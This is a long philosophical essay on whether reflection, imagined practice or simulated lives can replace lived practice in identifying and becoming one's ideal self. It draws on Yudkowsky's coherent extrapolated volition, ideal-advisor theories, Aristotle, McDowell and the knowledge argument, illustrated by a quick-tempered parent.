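# Whether simulated reflection can substitute for lived practice in reaching an ideal self

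## The question and the procedures that raise it

Several theories in moral philosophy, and one well-known proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, rest on the idea of an ideal self, the person someone would be after the improvements they would endorse. People want many things only because they are ignorant, hurried or confused, so what they would want without those defects seems a better guide to their good than what they want now. An extrapolation procedure is any method for working out what an improved version of an actual person would want. In the best-known procedures, the improvements are mostly intellectual, such as more facts and more time to think. Many ethical traditions, including Aristotle's, give a much larger role to lived practice, which means repeated action in real situations, with real results and other people's responses. Whether thinking, imagining or simulating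 could replace that practice is an open question, and the answer may differ for the different things that practice produces.

A parent with a quick temper might shout at one of her two small children most mornings before they leave for school. She doesn't believe that shouting works. She has read parenting books, knows the arguments for patience, and can explain to a friend why a frightened child learns little besides fear. She wants to be patient and is sorry most evenings, but she shouts again the next morning when a shoe goes missing.

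Suppose a procedure gave her all the facts and unlimited time to think. Some of what she learned would help her become a more patient parent. She might discover that nearly all her outbursts follow a bad night's sleep, and start packing the school bags the evening before. But she already believes she should be patient, which is the conclusion more thinking would reach, and she still shouts. So a missing argument probably isn't what separates her from the parent she wants to be.

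### Coherent extrapolated volition

The proposal about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is about what goal to give a machine far more capable than people. Yudkowsky feared that any list of moral principles programmers wrote would contain mistakes, and that the machine would impose those mistakes on everyone permanently. He wanted the machine to work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and to use the answer to decide what to build next.

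Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would have chosen that box had he known. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. He would be disappointed and wish he had picked the other box, and "box A" was only his guess at "the box with the diamond". The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that people skip the extrapolation and say that Fred wants box B.

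The full formula, which Yudkowsky calls poetic, is harder. It describes our collective wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Four more clauses govern what to do with the results.

"Knew more" covers Fred and the boxes, where we correct the false belief and see what the person then chooses. "Thought faster" covers people who have the facts but haven't worked through them. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see a far simpler way after another week of thought. He extends the clause to include thinking smarter. The parent's idea of packing the bags the night before would fall under "thought faster".

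The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" covers her temper. Yudkowsky observes that everyone has parts they would change if they could, and that people can want things they do not want to want. His example is a hatred that Fred would disown. The extrapolation should therefore take a person's wish to be better as an input and follow it. So the 2004 formula does point to the patient parent, since patience is what she wishes for, but it does not specify how she would become patient. Yudkowsky admits that the whole essay sets out what he wants and not how to do it. He also notes that the wish to be better can make a person either easier or harder to predict. Prediction is harder when someone has not settled what kind of person to be, because hundreds of smaller choices depend on that decision.

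Yudkowsky includes the clause "had grown up farther together" because people do not develop alone. He does not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions in a padded cell. A good model would include other people and the social pressures that make people kinder, though it might leave out influences that people judge not worth having. This clause comes closer to lived practice than the others do because it brings in time and the responses of other people, who for the parent would include the two children.

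The remaining clauses matter mainly when the procedure is applied to a population. The procedure should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and where humanity's future depends on choices people have not yet made, it should keep their options open. It should also act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which depends on how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the machine first works out which of Fred's desires he would want it to count. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself if people turn out to want that.

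Yudkowsky proposes a measure called "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he or she is now. At short distance the person would readily agree. At medium distance agreement would take long education and argument, and at long distance the person would find the wish incomprehensible. The patient parent is a very short distance away, because the actual parent already agrees with her, but becoming her may still take years. The gap between them is not the gap in understanding that Yudkowsky's distance measures.

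The 2004 essay treats improvement as more than gaining information. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who must say how to write a safe AI, and says that Fred would have to learn new skills and face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. This education would take years, and Freds who were educated differently would write different AIs. In an answer to a reader, Yudkowsky also mentions checking a person's opinion "after growing up for fifty years".

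Later summaries are simpler and omit most of this, including two entries on the explanatory website Arbital. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI does what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or could modify themselves. For a single person, the entry gives three "core directions": more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which means greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* repeats these three directions, none of which is practice, as part of a theory of what "right" means.

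One of Arbital's examples of what the list can do is a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind about the ban. The example doesn't cover whether the bitterness would also go away. That is the question that corresponds to the parent's trouble, since she doesn't need to change her mind.

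These entries stipulate the better self-control that she seems to lack. We imagine a version of her who has more of it and ask what that version wants. This leaves out how a person gains self-control and what else she would acquire along the way. A parent who holds back a shout every morning through clenched teeth has self-control but is still not patient. Arbital concedes that self-control raises further questions about which parts of a person should control which other parts.

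### An older family of theories

Long before anyone proposed such a procedure for a machine, philosophers used procedures with the same structure to explain what it is for something to be good for a person. These accounts are usually called full-information theories. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must connect with what moves her and that her motives improve when she understands the facts. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, considered defining a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. He thought this definition admissible but preferred one that gave reason some authority over desire. Richard Brandt identified the good with what a person would still desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman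 (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes the patient as putting before his own mind, "repeatedly and vividly", each fact that could affect his desires, drawing on the accepted science of the day, publicly available evidence and logic. Peter Railton asked what a person would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in reasoning. Murphy (1999) points out that only Railton relies on a desire about desires, and that Brandt requires only established facts, while Sidgwick and Railton require complete information.

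*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote, uses an example to explain the reason for Railton's extra step. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Because the two have different needs, it makes sense to ask what the informed self would advise the actual one to do. Rosati (1995) calls the whole family of such theories "Ideal Advisor" views. The parent also needs this sort of advice, since she may badly need a rule about leaving the room and counting to twenty that her patient counterpart has no use for.

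Philosophers have raised serious objections to these advisors. Some of the objections question whether anyone could fairly judge lives she has not lived. Railton's version still draws criticism, as in Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025). Meanwhile, the two literatures have grown closer. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference entry last edited in April 2026, people now often use Yudkowsky's phrase for what an idealized version of a person would want, even when they aren't discussing how to build AI.

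### Identifying an ideal self and becoming one

Reaching an ideal self can mean either identifying that self, by finding out what it would want, or becoming it. A doctor can work out what someone's blood pressure should be without lowering it. Similarly, a parent might perfectly describe the patient parent they want to be and still shout at their children.

Extrapolation procedures are tools for identifying a person's good. crazy88 and the co-author distinguish this from the aim of philosophers with an ideal-advisor theory, who want to define that good. Extrapolating one person's volition is a technique by which an AI could come to know it with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that running his procedure would make anyone better. He hopes it would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he expects people to go on making their own decisions in the meantime.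 Sidgwick wrote that a person can recognise goodness in someone else's conduct without being able to do the same, because there are many excellences of behaviour that no effort of will can attain, "at least directly and at the moment".

Practice may be needed to identify the ideal self as well as to become it. The parent now imagines that her ideal self never gets angry. Suppose two years of real mornings would teach her that some anger is appropriate when one child hurts the other, and that she wants to be angry briefly and then let it go. Call the person she would be after a given course of lived practice her practised self. If her practised self wants something she would never have arrived at by argument, a procedure that skips the practice describes the wrong ideal self, however careful the reasoning. How often this happens, and how much it matters when the estimate only has to be roughly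 right, depend on what practice teaches and how much of living through something the procedure reproduces.

### Three grades of simulated reflection

Simulated reflection is any process that substitutes for living through something, and it has three grades. Reflection alone is reasoning from more facts and arguments, without rehearsing actions or experiences. Arbital's three directions are reflection alone, apart from the stipulated self-control.

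Imagined practice is rehearsing actions or situations in the mind. In the evening, the parent pictures the missing shoe, the clock, the heat rising in her face, and the low voice she means to use. Full-information theories involve something a little like this. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati, sums them up as appealing to what a person would want if she grasped her situation and her possible lives both intellectually and imaginatively, and Brandt's patient repeats the facts to himself vividly. But these people picture facts and outcomes, whereas the parent would be rehearsing her own conduct under pressure.

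A simulated life is a detailed computation of a person acting, failing and changing over time in a modelled world. Yudkowsky's fifty years of growing up would be a simulated life if the machine computed them step by step. Such a simulation can contain something very like practice, since the modelled children answer back and the modelled parent shouts, regrets it and tries again. It has different weak points, such as whether the model is accurate. Even a perfect simulation would make only the modelled parent patient and leave the real one unchanged. It might fully identify her ideal self without helping her become it, unless something passed from the model back to her.

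Someone who says that reflection can replace practice could mean any of these grades, and evidence against one need not count against the others. The parent's failure to argue herself into patience is evidence that reflection alone can't replace practice, but it is hardly evidence that a simulated life can't.

### What practice would give the parent

"Practice" also covers more than one thing. If the parent spent two years of mornings learning patience, she would gain at least four things, and a substitute might supply only some of them.

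She would have acquaintance, which is knowledge of an experience gained by having it. She would know what it is like to stay calm through twenty minutes of screaming and then have the child come over to her unprompted, which she now knows only from descriptions.

She would have the skill to notice her jaw tightening before she shouted, tell a tired child from a defiant one, and know what to say to get the child's shoes on.

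Her desires and feelings would have settled, so the missing shoe would make her less angry to begin with, and she would no longer half want to win. This distinguishes a patient parent from one who is holding back anger, though someone watching on any single morning might not see the difference.

Her conduct would also be reliable. She would keep her voice down on bad mornings as well as good ones, even when no one was watching or she had slept only four hours. Of the four qualities, this is probably the one her children would care about most. It is also the easiest to check from outside, since anyone in the house could count the mornings she shouted.

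## Why Aristotle held that virtue needs practice

Aristotle's *The Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BCE, gives probably the best-known argument that people can't think their way to a good character. The book is about how to live well, which he thought depended largely on the virtues, lasting traits such as courage, justice, good temper and temperance (moderation about bodily pleasures). He says people become just by doing just things, and someone who skips the doing "has no chance of ever becoming good". The quick-tempered parent lacks the virtue of good temper, and in his view no amount of reading would give it to her.

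Aristotle makes one claim about what virtue is and another about how people acquire it. Someone could agree that patience is more than a set of good arguments and still doubt that years of practice are the only way to acquire it.

### Builders and harpists

At the start of Book 2, Aristotle distinguishes intellectual virtue, which comes mostly from teaching, from moral virtue, which comes from habit. He argues that nobody has moral virtue by nature, because nothing can form a habit that runs against its nature. A stone thrown upwards ten thousand times will still fall. People's characters do change with training, so they can't be fixed by nature as the stone's fall is. People have by nature only the capacity for virtue, and they complete it through habit.

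Aristotle held that we acquire virtues by exercising them, as we do crafts, whereas we have sight and hearing before we use them. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just actions and brave by doing brave ones. He adds that lawmakers rely on this when they try to make citizens good by forming habits in them.

Practice can also make people worse. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why learners need teachers. Aristotle gives anger as another example, since people become good-tempered or short-tempered depending on how they behave when provoked. So the parent has spent years practising shouting. Aristotle also says that childhood habits make "all the difference", which is discouraging for someone who starts in her thirties.

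The English word "habit" can be misleading. Curzer (2023) says that people choose their habitual actions, so slipping into a routine without thought is not habituation. He compares virtue to a complex skill like cabinet-making and warns against comparing it to hammering. The habits that make up a character include habits of perception, passion, desire and choice as well as action. For the parent, this would mean noticing that the child is frightened, feeling less angry, wanting a calm morning more than she wants to win, and choosing to speak quietly. If she trained herself only to keep her voice down, she would develop just one of these five kinds of habit.

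Aristotle's example of the stone shows at most that virtue isn't inborn, and his comparison with crafts makes it plausible that repetition is the usual way to acquire it. Neither argument rules out other ways of becoming virtuous.

### Acting justly before being just

In the fourth chapter of the same book, Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just things. Someone who does just things would seem to be just already, as someone who writes correct sentences would seem to know grammar.

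Aristotle replies that this isn't true even of grammar. A person can write a correct sentence by luck or because someone told them what to write. They know grammar only when the sentence comes from their own knowledge of it. Russell (2023) treats this as an everyday fact about learning, since people learn to play an instrument expertly by first playing it as beginners. A learner can therefore do a just thing, with help, before she is just.

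Aristotle's other reply is that virtue differs from skill. A well-made table is good regardless of who made it or what he was thinking. To act virtuously, a person must also be in the right condition. He must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and stable character.

Suppose the parent keeps her voice low on Tuesday because her mother-in-law is staying, and on Wednesday because she happened to sleep nine hours. On both mornings she does what a patient person would do, but on Tuesday she acts to protect her reputation, and on Wednesday her calm comes from a good night's sleep rather than a stable character. *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills* (Echeñique, 2018) gives an example of missing knowledge, in which a man hands his creditor an envelope that he thinks holds a love letter but actually holds the money he owes. The creditor gets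 paid, which is a just result, but the man has hardly acted justly.

Aristotle then says that knowledge is the only one of these conditions that a skill requires, and that for virtue it is "of little or no avail". He holds that the other two are all-important and come from repeatedly doing just and temperate things. The knowledge on his list seems to be little more than awareness of what one is doing, such as knowing what is in the envelope. He isn't dismissing practical wisdom, the understanding that lets someone work out what to do in varied circumstances. *Aristotle on learning to be good* (Burnyeat, 1980) points out that he requires practical wisdom for full virtue elsewhere in the *Ethics*.

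Aristotle rejects theory as a replacement for action. He complains that most people take refuge in theories and expect philosophy to make them good, like a sick man who listens attentively to his doctor but follows none of the orders. The parent with a shelf of parenting books resembles this patient. Aristotle's comparison is a jibe, though, and only experiments on people who study ethics could show how fair it is. It also implies that theory has some use, since the sick man does learn from his doctor what would cure him.

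### Where virtue and skill part

Echeñique thinks virtue and skill differ in what makes their results good, whereas many commentators think virtue simply requires two conditions beyond the knowledge that skill requires. If an ape typed a grammatically perfect English sentence by chance, the sentence would be no worse for the lack of knowledge behind it. But the agent's reasons and character are part of what makes an action good, so when someone repays a debt by mistake, the repayment is less good than if they had meant it.

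If virtue were valuable only for the good results it reliably produces, as skill is, anything that produced them as reliably would be worth as much. A device that buzzed whenever the parent's voice rose, and always stopped her in time, would be as good as patience. Echeñique thinks Aristotle rejects this view, and the text supports him. Aristotle says that the goodness of a well-made product lies in the product itself, but denies that an act is done justly merely because it has the right outward character.

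The children would still benefit a good deal from the buzzer. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, distinguishes virtuous actions from acting virtuously. A virtuous action, such as a generous gift, aims at something beyond itself, in this case the recipient's benefit. Acting virtuously means doing such an action as an exercise of one's own good character, which is an end in itself and part of the giver's own happiness. With the buzzer, the parent would do many of the things a patient person does without acting patiently. How much she would be missing depends on whether we are asking about her children's good or hers, and theories of the ideal self are mostly about a person's own good.

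### What the learner has to bring

It is hard to see how repeating an action for the wrong reason could teach someone to do it for the right one. A boy whose parents pay him to share his toys may simply learn to share for money. Jimenez (2016), in *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions*, answers that proper habituation already involves the right motive. Learners do virtuous actions for the sake of the noble (in Greek the *kalon*, what is fine or admirable), even though they don't yet have the settled dispositions of a virtuous person. On this view becoming virtuous is a continuous process, with no unexplained jump from acting for rewards to acting virtuously. Her later book, *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, also treats the process as continuous and gives the sense of shame a large part in it, because shame lets learners start to see noble action as a virtuous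 person sees it.

Hampson (2021) argues in *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation* that Aristotle's puzzle starts from the assumption that virtue is reducible to virtuous action. If being just were nothing more than doing just things, anyone who did a just thing would already be just and would have no reason to practise. Scholars usually suppose that the puzzle starts from the assumption that virtue comes before virtuous action, which makes it mysterious how a learner could begin. On Hampson's reading, Aristotle's conditions show what the act alone lacks, and repetition supplies it. Aristotle is therefore defending the necessity of practice, rather than its possibility, as the usual reading holds. The end of the chapter fits Hampson's reading well, because Aristotle's targets there are people who think they can do without practice.

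Hampson also disagrees that the learner must start with good motives. In *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle* (2022), she argues that the learner discovers something by doing virtuous actions, and that the practice can transform her motives. This depends on a difference between how someone sees her own actions and how she sees other people's. Suppose the parent starts counting to twenty only because the neighbours have complained about the noise. A few weeks later she realises that her younger child no longer flinches when she walks in, and from then on the neighbours are no longer her reason for counting. She might have watched a patient friend for months without learning what it is like to be someone her own child isn't afraid of.

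Aristotle's text gives some support to both views on whether a learner needs good motives. A sentence is still correct when the writer was only following instructions, which suggests that a learner's motives needn't be good. But Aristotle also says that dispositions arise out of similar activities, and sharing for money isn't very similar to sharing because it is right. Most learners probably have mixed motives anyway, like the parent who cares about both the neighbours and her children.

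On Jimenez's account, the actual parent already has the patient parent's motive in an unsteady form, so an extrapolation procedure that begins from who she wishes to be starts with the right motive. But if Hampson is right, practice itself produces some of the patient parent's motives, and a procedure that only worked out the consequences of the actual parent's present wishes could miss them.

### Learning to enjoy the right things

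Burnyeat's essay suggests how doing something could teach a person what it is worth. Aristotle says that his lectures on ethics are only for people with a good upbringing. According to Burnyeat, these people already know that certain actions are noble or just, which he calls "the that", and the lectures teach them why, which is "the because". Aristotle lists induction, perception and habituation among the ways of getting starting points such as "the that". We learn by perception that fire is hot, and Burnyeat takes the list to mean that habituation is also a way of finding something out. Smith (1988) summarises the essay as saying that habituation supplies an essential element of knowledge as well as habits of choice.

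A boy whose father tells him that it is just to share his belongings may believe it, but Burnyeat says that he has learned it only in the weak sense that his father taught it to him. He has learned it properly when the judgement is his own and has become second nature, and the sign of this is that he enjoys sharing. Aristotle uses pleasure as a test of character in general. A man who gladly gives up a bodily pleasure is temperate, while a man who gives it up resentfully is self-indulgent, although an observer might see no difference between them.

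The argument about knowledge starts from the claim that virtuous people choose just actions for what they are, so enjoying those actions properly means enjoying them as just. Someone who enjoys an action in this way already appreciates that its justice makes it worth doing. So a person who hasn't learned to enjoy just actions doesn't yet fully appreciate their value, and Burnyeat says that learning to enjoy them "does take time and practice".

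This account can seem circular, because the boy can't enjoy sharing as just until he sees that it is just, and enjoyment was supposed to help him see it. Burnyeat answers that the boy first takes his father's word for it and then finds out for himself that his father was right. But this depends on the father having been right. A boy who grows up in a violent gang may come to enjoy cruelty and feel that he too has discovered something about its value. So enjoying an action can't prove that it is good. At most, enjoyment is how someone with good guidance comes to see for himself that what he was taught is true. A practised self therefore isn't an authority on how to live merely because it has practised, and anyone who extrapolates such a self must decide which practices to include.

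Practical wisdom also takes more than enjoying the right things. In *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics* (2019), Jimenez argues that good habits give a person a grasp of the proper ends of action, but that deciding well also requires experience (*empeiria*). The parent could sincerely love calm mornings and still not know how to get a shoe onto a four-year-old who has gone rigid.

### If virtue is knowledge

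Socrates held that virtue is knowledge, and Aristotle was partly reacting against him. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates considers people who say that pleasure overcame them although they knew better. He thinks they measured badly, because nearby pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do. Someone with an art of measurement would see their true sizes and choose accordingly. When the parent shouts, she gets immediate relief and a child who moves. The harms come later, so they look small to her at the time. If Socrates is right, teaching her to measure them would be enough to stop the shouting. A procedure that gave her ideal knowledge would also make her patient, and Aristotle's long practice would be at best a slow way to gain that knowledge.

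*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) draws on Aristotle to make a modern case for the same identification, using kindness as its example. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it. She acts because the situation requires it, not from blind instinct like that of a lioness defending her cubs, so she must be aware of the requirement. She therefore has a reliable sensitivity, something like a perceptual capacity, to what kindness requires, and what she learns through it counts as knowledge. If she also needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, her act wouldn't be an expression of kindness. So what she sees is her whole reason for acting, and it fully explains what she does. Since a virtue is the state that explains virtuous actions, McDowell concludes that the virtue is this sensitivity.

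McDowell adds that kindness alone isn't enough to act well every time. Sometimes what matters about a situation is that one person has a right to something, rather than that another will be upset. To notice this, a kind person also needs the sensitivity that belongs to fairness. The same goes for the other virtues, so McDowell treats them all as one complex ability to recognise what situations require.

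If this is correct, full knowledge is enough to make a person good. A version of the parent who knew everything, as in Arbital's description, might seem to gain patience from that knowledge alone.

But McDowell argues that nobody could write down the knowledge he has in mind. However subtle a set of rules was, its author would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. People learn from a few examples, with some discussion of why this was the thing to do, and then handle new cases unaided. He thinks this works because they share a great deal with their teachers, including a sense of which things are alike. They know what to do on each occasion "by being a certain kind of person".

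So McDowell gives less support to reflection alone than he first seems to. He holds that anyone who fully sees what a situation requires will do it, and Aristotle could agree and still insist that people need practice to see it. McDowell himself says he has hardly discussed how people acquire virtue.

### The test of weakness of will

Weakness of will (*akrasia* in Greek, often translated as "incontinence") is acting against one's better judgement. The parent's mornings look like a clear case, and they are a problem for anyone who identifies virtue with knowledge. If two people could see a situation in exactly the same way and only one acted well, something other than what they saw would have to explain the difference.

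Socrates would have to say that she didn't really know better at the time, which is hard to believe of someone who thinks, halfway through a sentence, "I'm doing it again". McDowell prefers a milder answer he finds in Aristotle, that she does in a way see what the patient parent sees, but a desire clouds her appreciation of it. In Book 7 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle compares people in this state to drunkards who recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without fully grasping them, and to students who have just begun a subject and can string its phrases together but don't yet know it. The knowledge has to become part of them, he says, and that takes time. So even where Aristotle comes closest to Socrates, he doesn't think that repeating the right words is enough.

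McDowell relies on a demanding picture of how virtuous people judge. He thinks that when courage requires a soldier to stay, a truly courageous soldier sees the situation in a way that makes the danger no reason at all to leave. Most of us would instead imagine him weighing the danger against his duty and finding that duty weighs more. For McDowell, someone who feels the pull to leave and masters it is merely continent, or self-controlled, and doesn't see the situation as the virtuous person does. The parent who gets through the morning with clenched teeth doesn't count as patient for McDowell either, because a patient parent wouldn't see winning the argument about the shoe as any reason to raise her voice.

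Some philosophers find this picture of human virtue implausible and would prefer to say that virtuous people can recognise what they lose by acting well but, unlike self-controlled people, feel no conflict about it. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues against this compromise on the grounds that, if a virtuous person can lose something by acting well and be justifiably upset about it, there is no principled reason why she couldn't also feel torn. *Virtuous construal in defense of silencing* defends McDowell's view, presenting silencing as psychologically plausible, compatible with ordinary feeling, and perhaps not confined to the virtuous. That last suggestion seems right, because when a toddler runs towards a road, hardly any parent weighs the danger against spilling her coffee.

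McDowell's defence may be too easy. If every failure to act well proves that the person's view was clouded, no failure could ever count against it. He does grant that people can act against the reason they judge to be best without any clouding of their judgement. He denies only that they can do this while seeing the situation as a virtuous person sees it. He also admits that a full treatment would take much more argument.

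The concession still allows for ordinary weakness of will, so the parent can judge correctly and still shout. To be patient, she would need to see the morning in a way that removed the temptation to win, and McDowell's argument gives no reason to think more facts would get her there. Reflection alone could make her patient only if Socrates' stronger claim were true, and her behavior in the mornings is evidence against it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since he could say that at eight the next morning she fails to measure what she knew in the evening. But then he needs to explain why more thinking in the evening would help.

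Weakness of will interferes much less with working out what the parent should do. Her evening self, or an ideal version of her who gives advice, can judge the case calmly because she isn't standing in the hallway dealing with a missing shoe. That judgement may still be wrong if, as Burnyeat and McDowell both suggest, seeing what matters takes training.

### Virtue without a history

If Aristotle is right that people need practice to become virtuous, the need could be causal or constitutive. It is causal if practice is just how human beings happen to acquire virtue, as they build large muscles by lifting things. It is constitutive if a character formed without practice wouldn't be virtuous at all, in the way that no pill could make someone a veteran, because being a veteran partly means having served.

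Aristotle's three conditions favour the causal reading. Knowing what one is doing, choosing it for its own sake and acting from a firm character all describe a person as she acts, and none of them is about her past. He adds that the last two come from repeated action, but Echeñique calls this a logically independent claim. Someone could accept the conditions and still think that people might meet them in another way. When Aristotle said, in seemingly absolute terms, that people have no chance of becoming good without practice, he was comparing practice with theory. He didn't discuss a machine that could rebuild a person overnight.

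Philosophers often test whether something depends on its history by imagining a duplicate without that history. In Donald Davidson's well-known example, lightning accidentally turns a dead tree in a swamp into Swampman, a physical replica of Davidson. Suppose a similar accident produced an exact copy of the parent as she would be after two years of learning patience. The copy remembers hundreds of mornings that never happened to her. She notices the child's frightened face and kneels to look for the shoe because the child needs help, and she would do the same tomorrow on four hours' sleep.

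On the causal reading, the copy is patient. She meets all three conditions, and the children would notice no difference. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that she has never learned anything. Burnyeat's boy has discovered for himself that sharing is just, whereas the copy has the attitudes of someone who made such a discovery but only false memories of making it. She also deserves no credit for her character, since she did nothing to form it.

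These replies have some force, but they seem to be about something other than patience. We might refuse to praise the copy for her efforts, and a child who wanted an apology for past shouting couldn't get one from her. It doesn't follow that she is impatient or only pretending to be patient. If we met her without knowing her origin, we would call her patient, and learning it would probably change our minds about her past but not her temper. The causal reading therefore looks more plausible for the trait itself, though credit for acquiring it requires a history. Someone who thinks virtue is by definition an achievement will disagree, and the example can't settle that.

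The debate about moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to improve people's motives, raises the same question in a less fanciful way. Thomas Douglas argues that people could permissibly use such means to weaken emotions that interfere with good motives, such as an impulse towards violent aggression. John Harris objects that freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and that there is no virtue in doing what one can't help doing. His objection may apply too broadly, because a person who became patient through years of practice may also find it nearly impossible to scream at a frightened child, and few people would think her less virtuous for that.

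A drug that only damped the parent's anger would fall short on either reading. She would shout less, but she wouldn't learn to tell a tired child from a defiant one, and she might also lose the brief anger she ought to feel when one child hurts the other. The drug would change only one of Curzer's five kinds of habit, passion, and would change it crudely. She might do better to take it for a few months while she practised, so that she had a few seconds to try something other than shouting. A drug precise enough to give her every disposition of the practised self would make her something like the duplicate, except that she would have a real past and would have chosen the change.

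### What each reading implies for the ideal self

On the causal reading, a procedure could identify the parent's ideal self without anyone going through the practice, provided it could work out what the practice would do to her. That would be difficult, because if Hampson and Burnyeat are right, practice changes what people want and what they can appreciate. The procedure would have to predict those changes, and giving the present parent more facts wouldn't be enough. She could become that self by any method that produced the same dispositions. Practice is the only such method she has now, but others could be developed. If a simulated life made a modelled parent patient, and someone found a way to pass her dispositions to the real parent, the real parent would be patient too.

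The constitutive reading matters much less for identifying the ideal self than for becoming it. We can often say what a veteran would think of a film about the war without enlisting, and a procedure could similarly estimate what the parent would want if she had lived through two years of practice. It would then describe a self whose virtue depends on a past that the parent doesn't have. To become that self, she would have to live through that past. Even if a drug or a transfer from a model gave her exactly the right dispositions, on this reading they would not be virtues, because she would lack the history that makes them so.

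On Socrates' view, the parent would need no practice, because enough knowledge would both show her what her ideal self wants and make her that self. For McDowell, fully seeing what each morning requires would be enough to make her patient, but a procedure that supplied facts and arguments might never enable her to see it. Reflection might then fail to turn her into her ideal self. It might also give a wrong description of that self, because nobody can write down everything a patient person sees.

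## What can be known only by having the experience

The parent has read many descriptions of calm mornings, but she has never stayed calm through twenty minutes of screaming. If she managed it, she would learn what it is like, which another parenting book probably could not have taught her. Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of knowledge using the experience of seeing red, a simpler example than patience.

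### Mary's room

In 1982 Frank Jackson described a brilliant scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and sees the world only on a black-and-white screen. She studies vision and learns every physical fact about it, such as which wavelengths reach the eye from the sky and how the brain then makes a person say "blue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, "physical" here covers everything about how the visual system works and what it causes people to do, and even the results of psychological experiments, provided those results contain no words for how things feel.

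Jackson thought it obvious that Mary would learn something when she left the room and saw a ripe tomato. She already had all the physical information, so he concluded that some information isn't physical. That would make physicalism, the view that everything is physical, false.

A theory of the ideal self can leave open whether physicalism is true, but Mary looks a lot like the person its procedure describes. She knows all the facts about her subject and reasons superbly, but she seems to lack something. Whether a procedure could supply what she lacks depends on what that is.

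A few philosophers deny that Mary, the imagined scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, lacks anything. Daniel Dennett thinks someone who knew all those facts could work out what colours look like. He argues that if a prankster showed Mary a blue banana, she would notice that it was the wrong colour. Most people doubt this. If Dennett is right, reflection could replace the experience, but only for someone with complete knowledge, and nobody knows nearly that much about what a calm morning does to a brain.

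### A new fact

In Jackson's view, Mary learns a fact that isn't physical, so more lessons in the physical facts couldn't have taught it to her. Better reasoning wouldn't help either. C. D. Broad made this point in 1925 by imagining an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who can see the structure of atoms. It would know exactly what ammonia does to the lining of someone's nose, but Broad thought the archangel could never deduce from this what ammonia smells like.

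Most physicalists reply that Mary gains new knowledge of an old fact. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten who he is and thinks he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he comes to know the same fact in a new way. Mary likewise already knew about the experience of red in scientific terms. Seeing the tomato gives her another concept of it, which people can form only by having the experience. She couldn't have reached that concept by reasoning from her scientific knowledge.

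Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna shows that experience can leave gaps in knowledge too. Marianna moves from a black-and-white room to one with abstract paintings and coloured chairs, but no bananas and no pictures of the sky. She now knows what it is like to see blue and to see red, but not which of them other people see when they look up on a clear day, and she might guess red. Someone could correct her by pointing at a blue chair. So a person who had every experience but few facts would also be a poor judge of her own good.

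### New abilities

David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, accepts that lessons can't teach anyone what Vegemite, a yeast spread, tastes like, but denies that they leave out any information. For Lewis, knowing what an experience is like means having abilities such as recognising it, imagining it and predicting one's own behaviour by imagining it. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily tell whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, adds the ability to remember the experience.

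Lewis thinks people may be rather like a machine with two functions. One stores the information the machine receives and reasons with it. The other makes a template of any pattern the machine is exposed to and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine may be unable to make a template from a description. If it has a complete description of a pattern but no template, it lacks the ability to recognise the pattern in this way, but it isn't missing any information about it.

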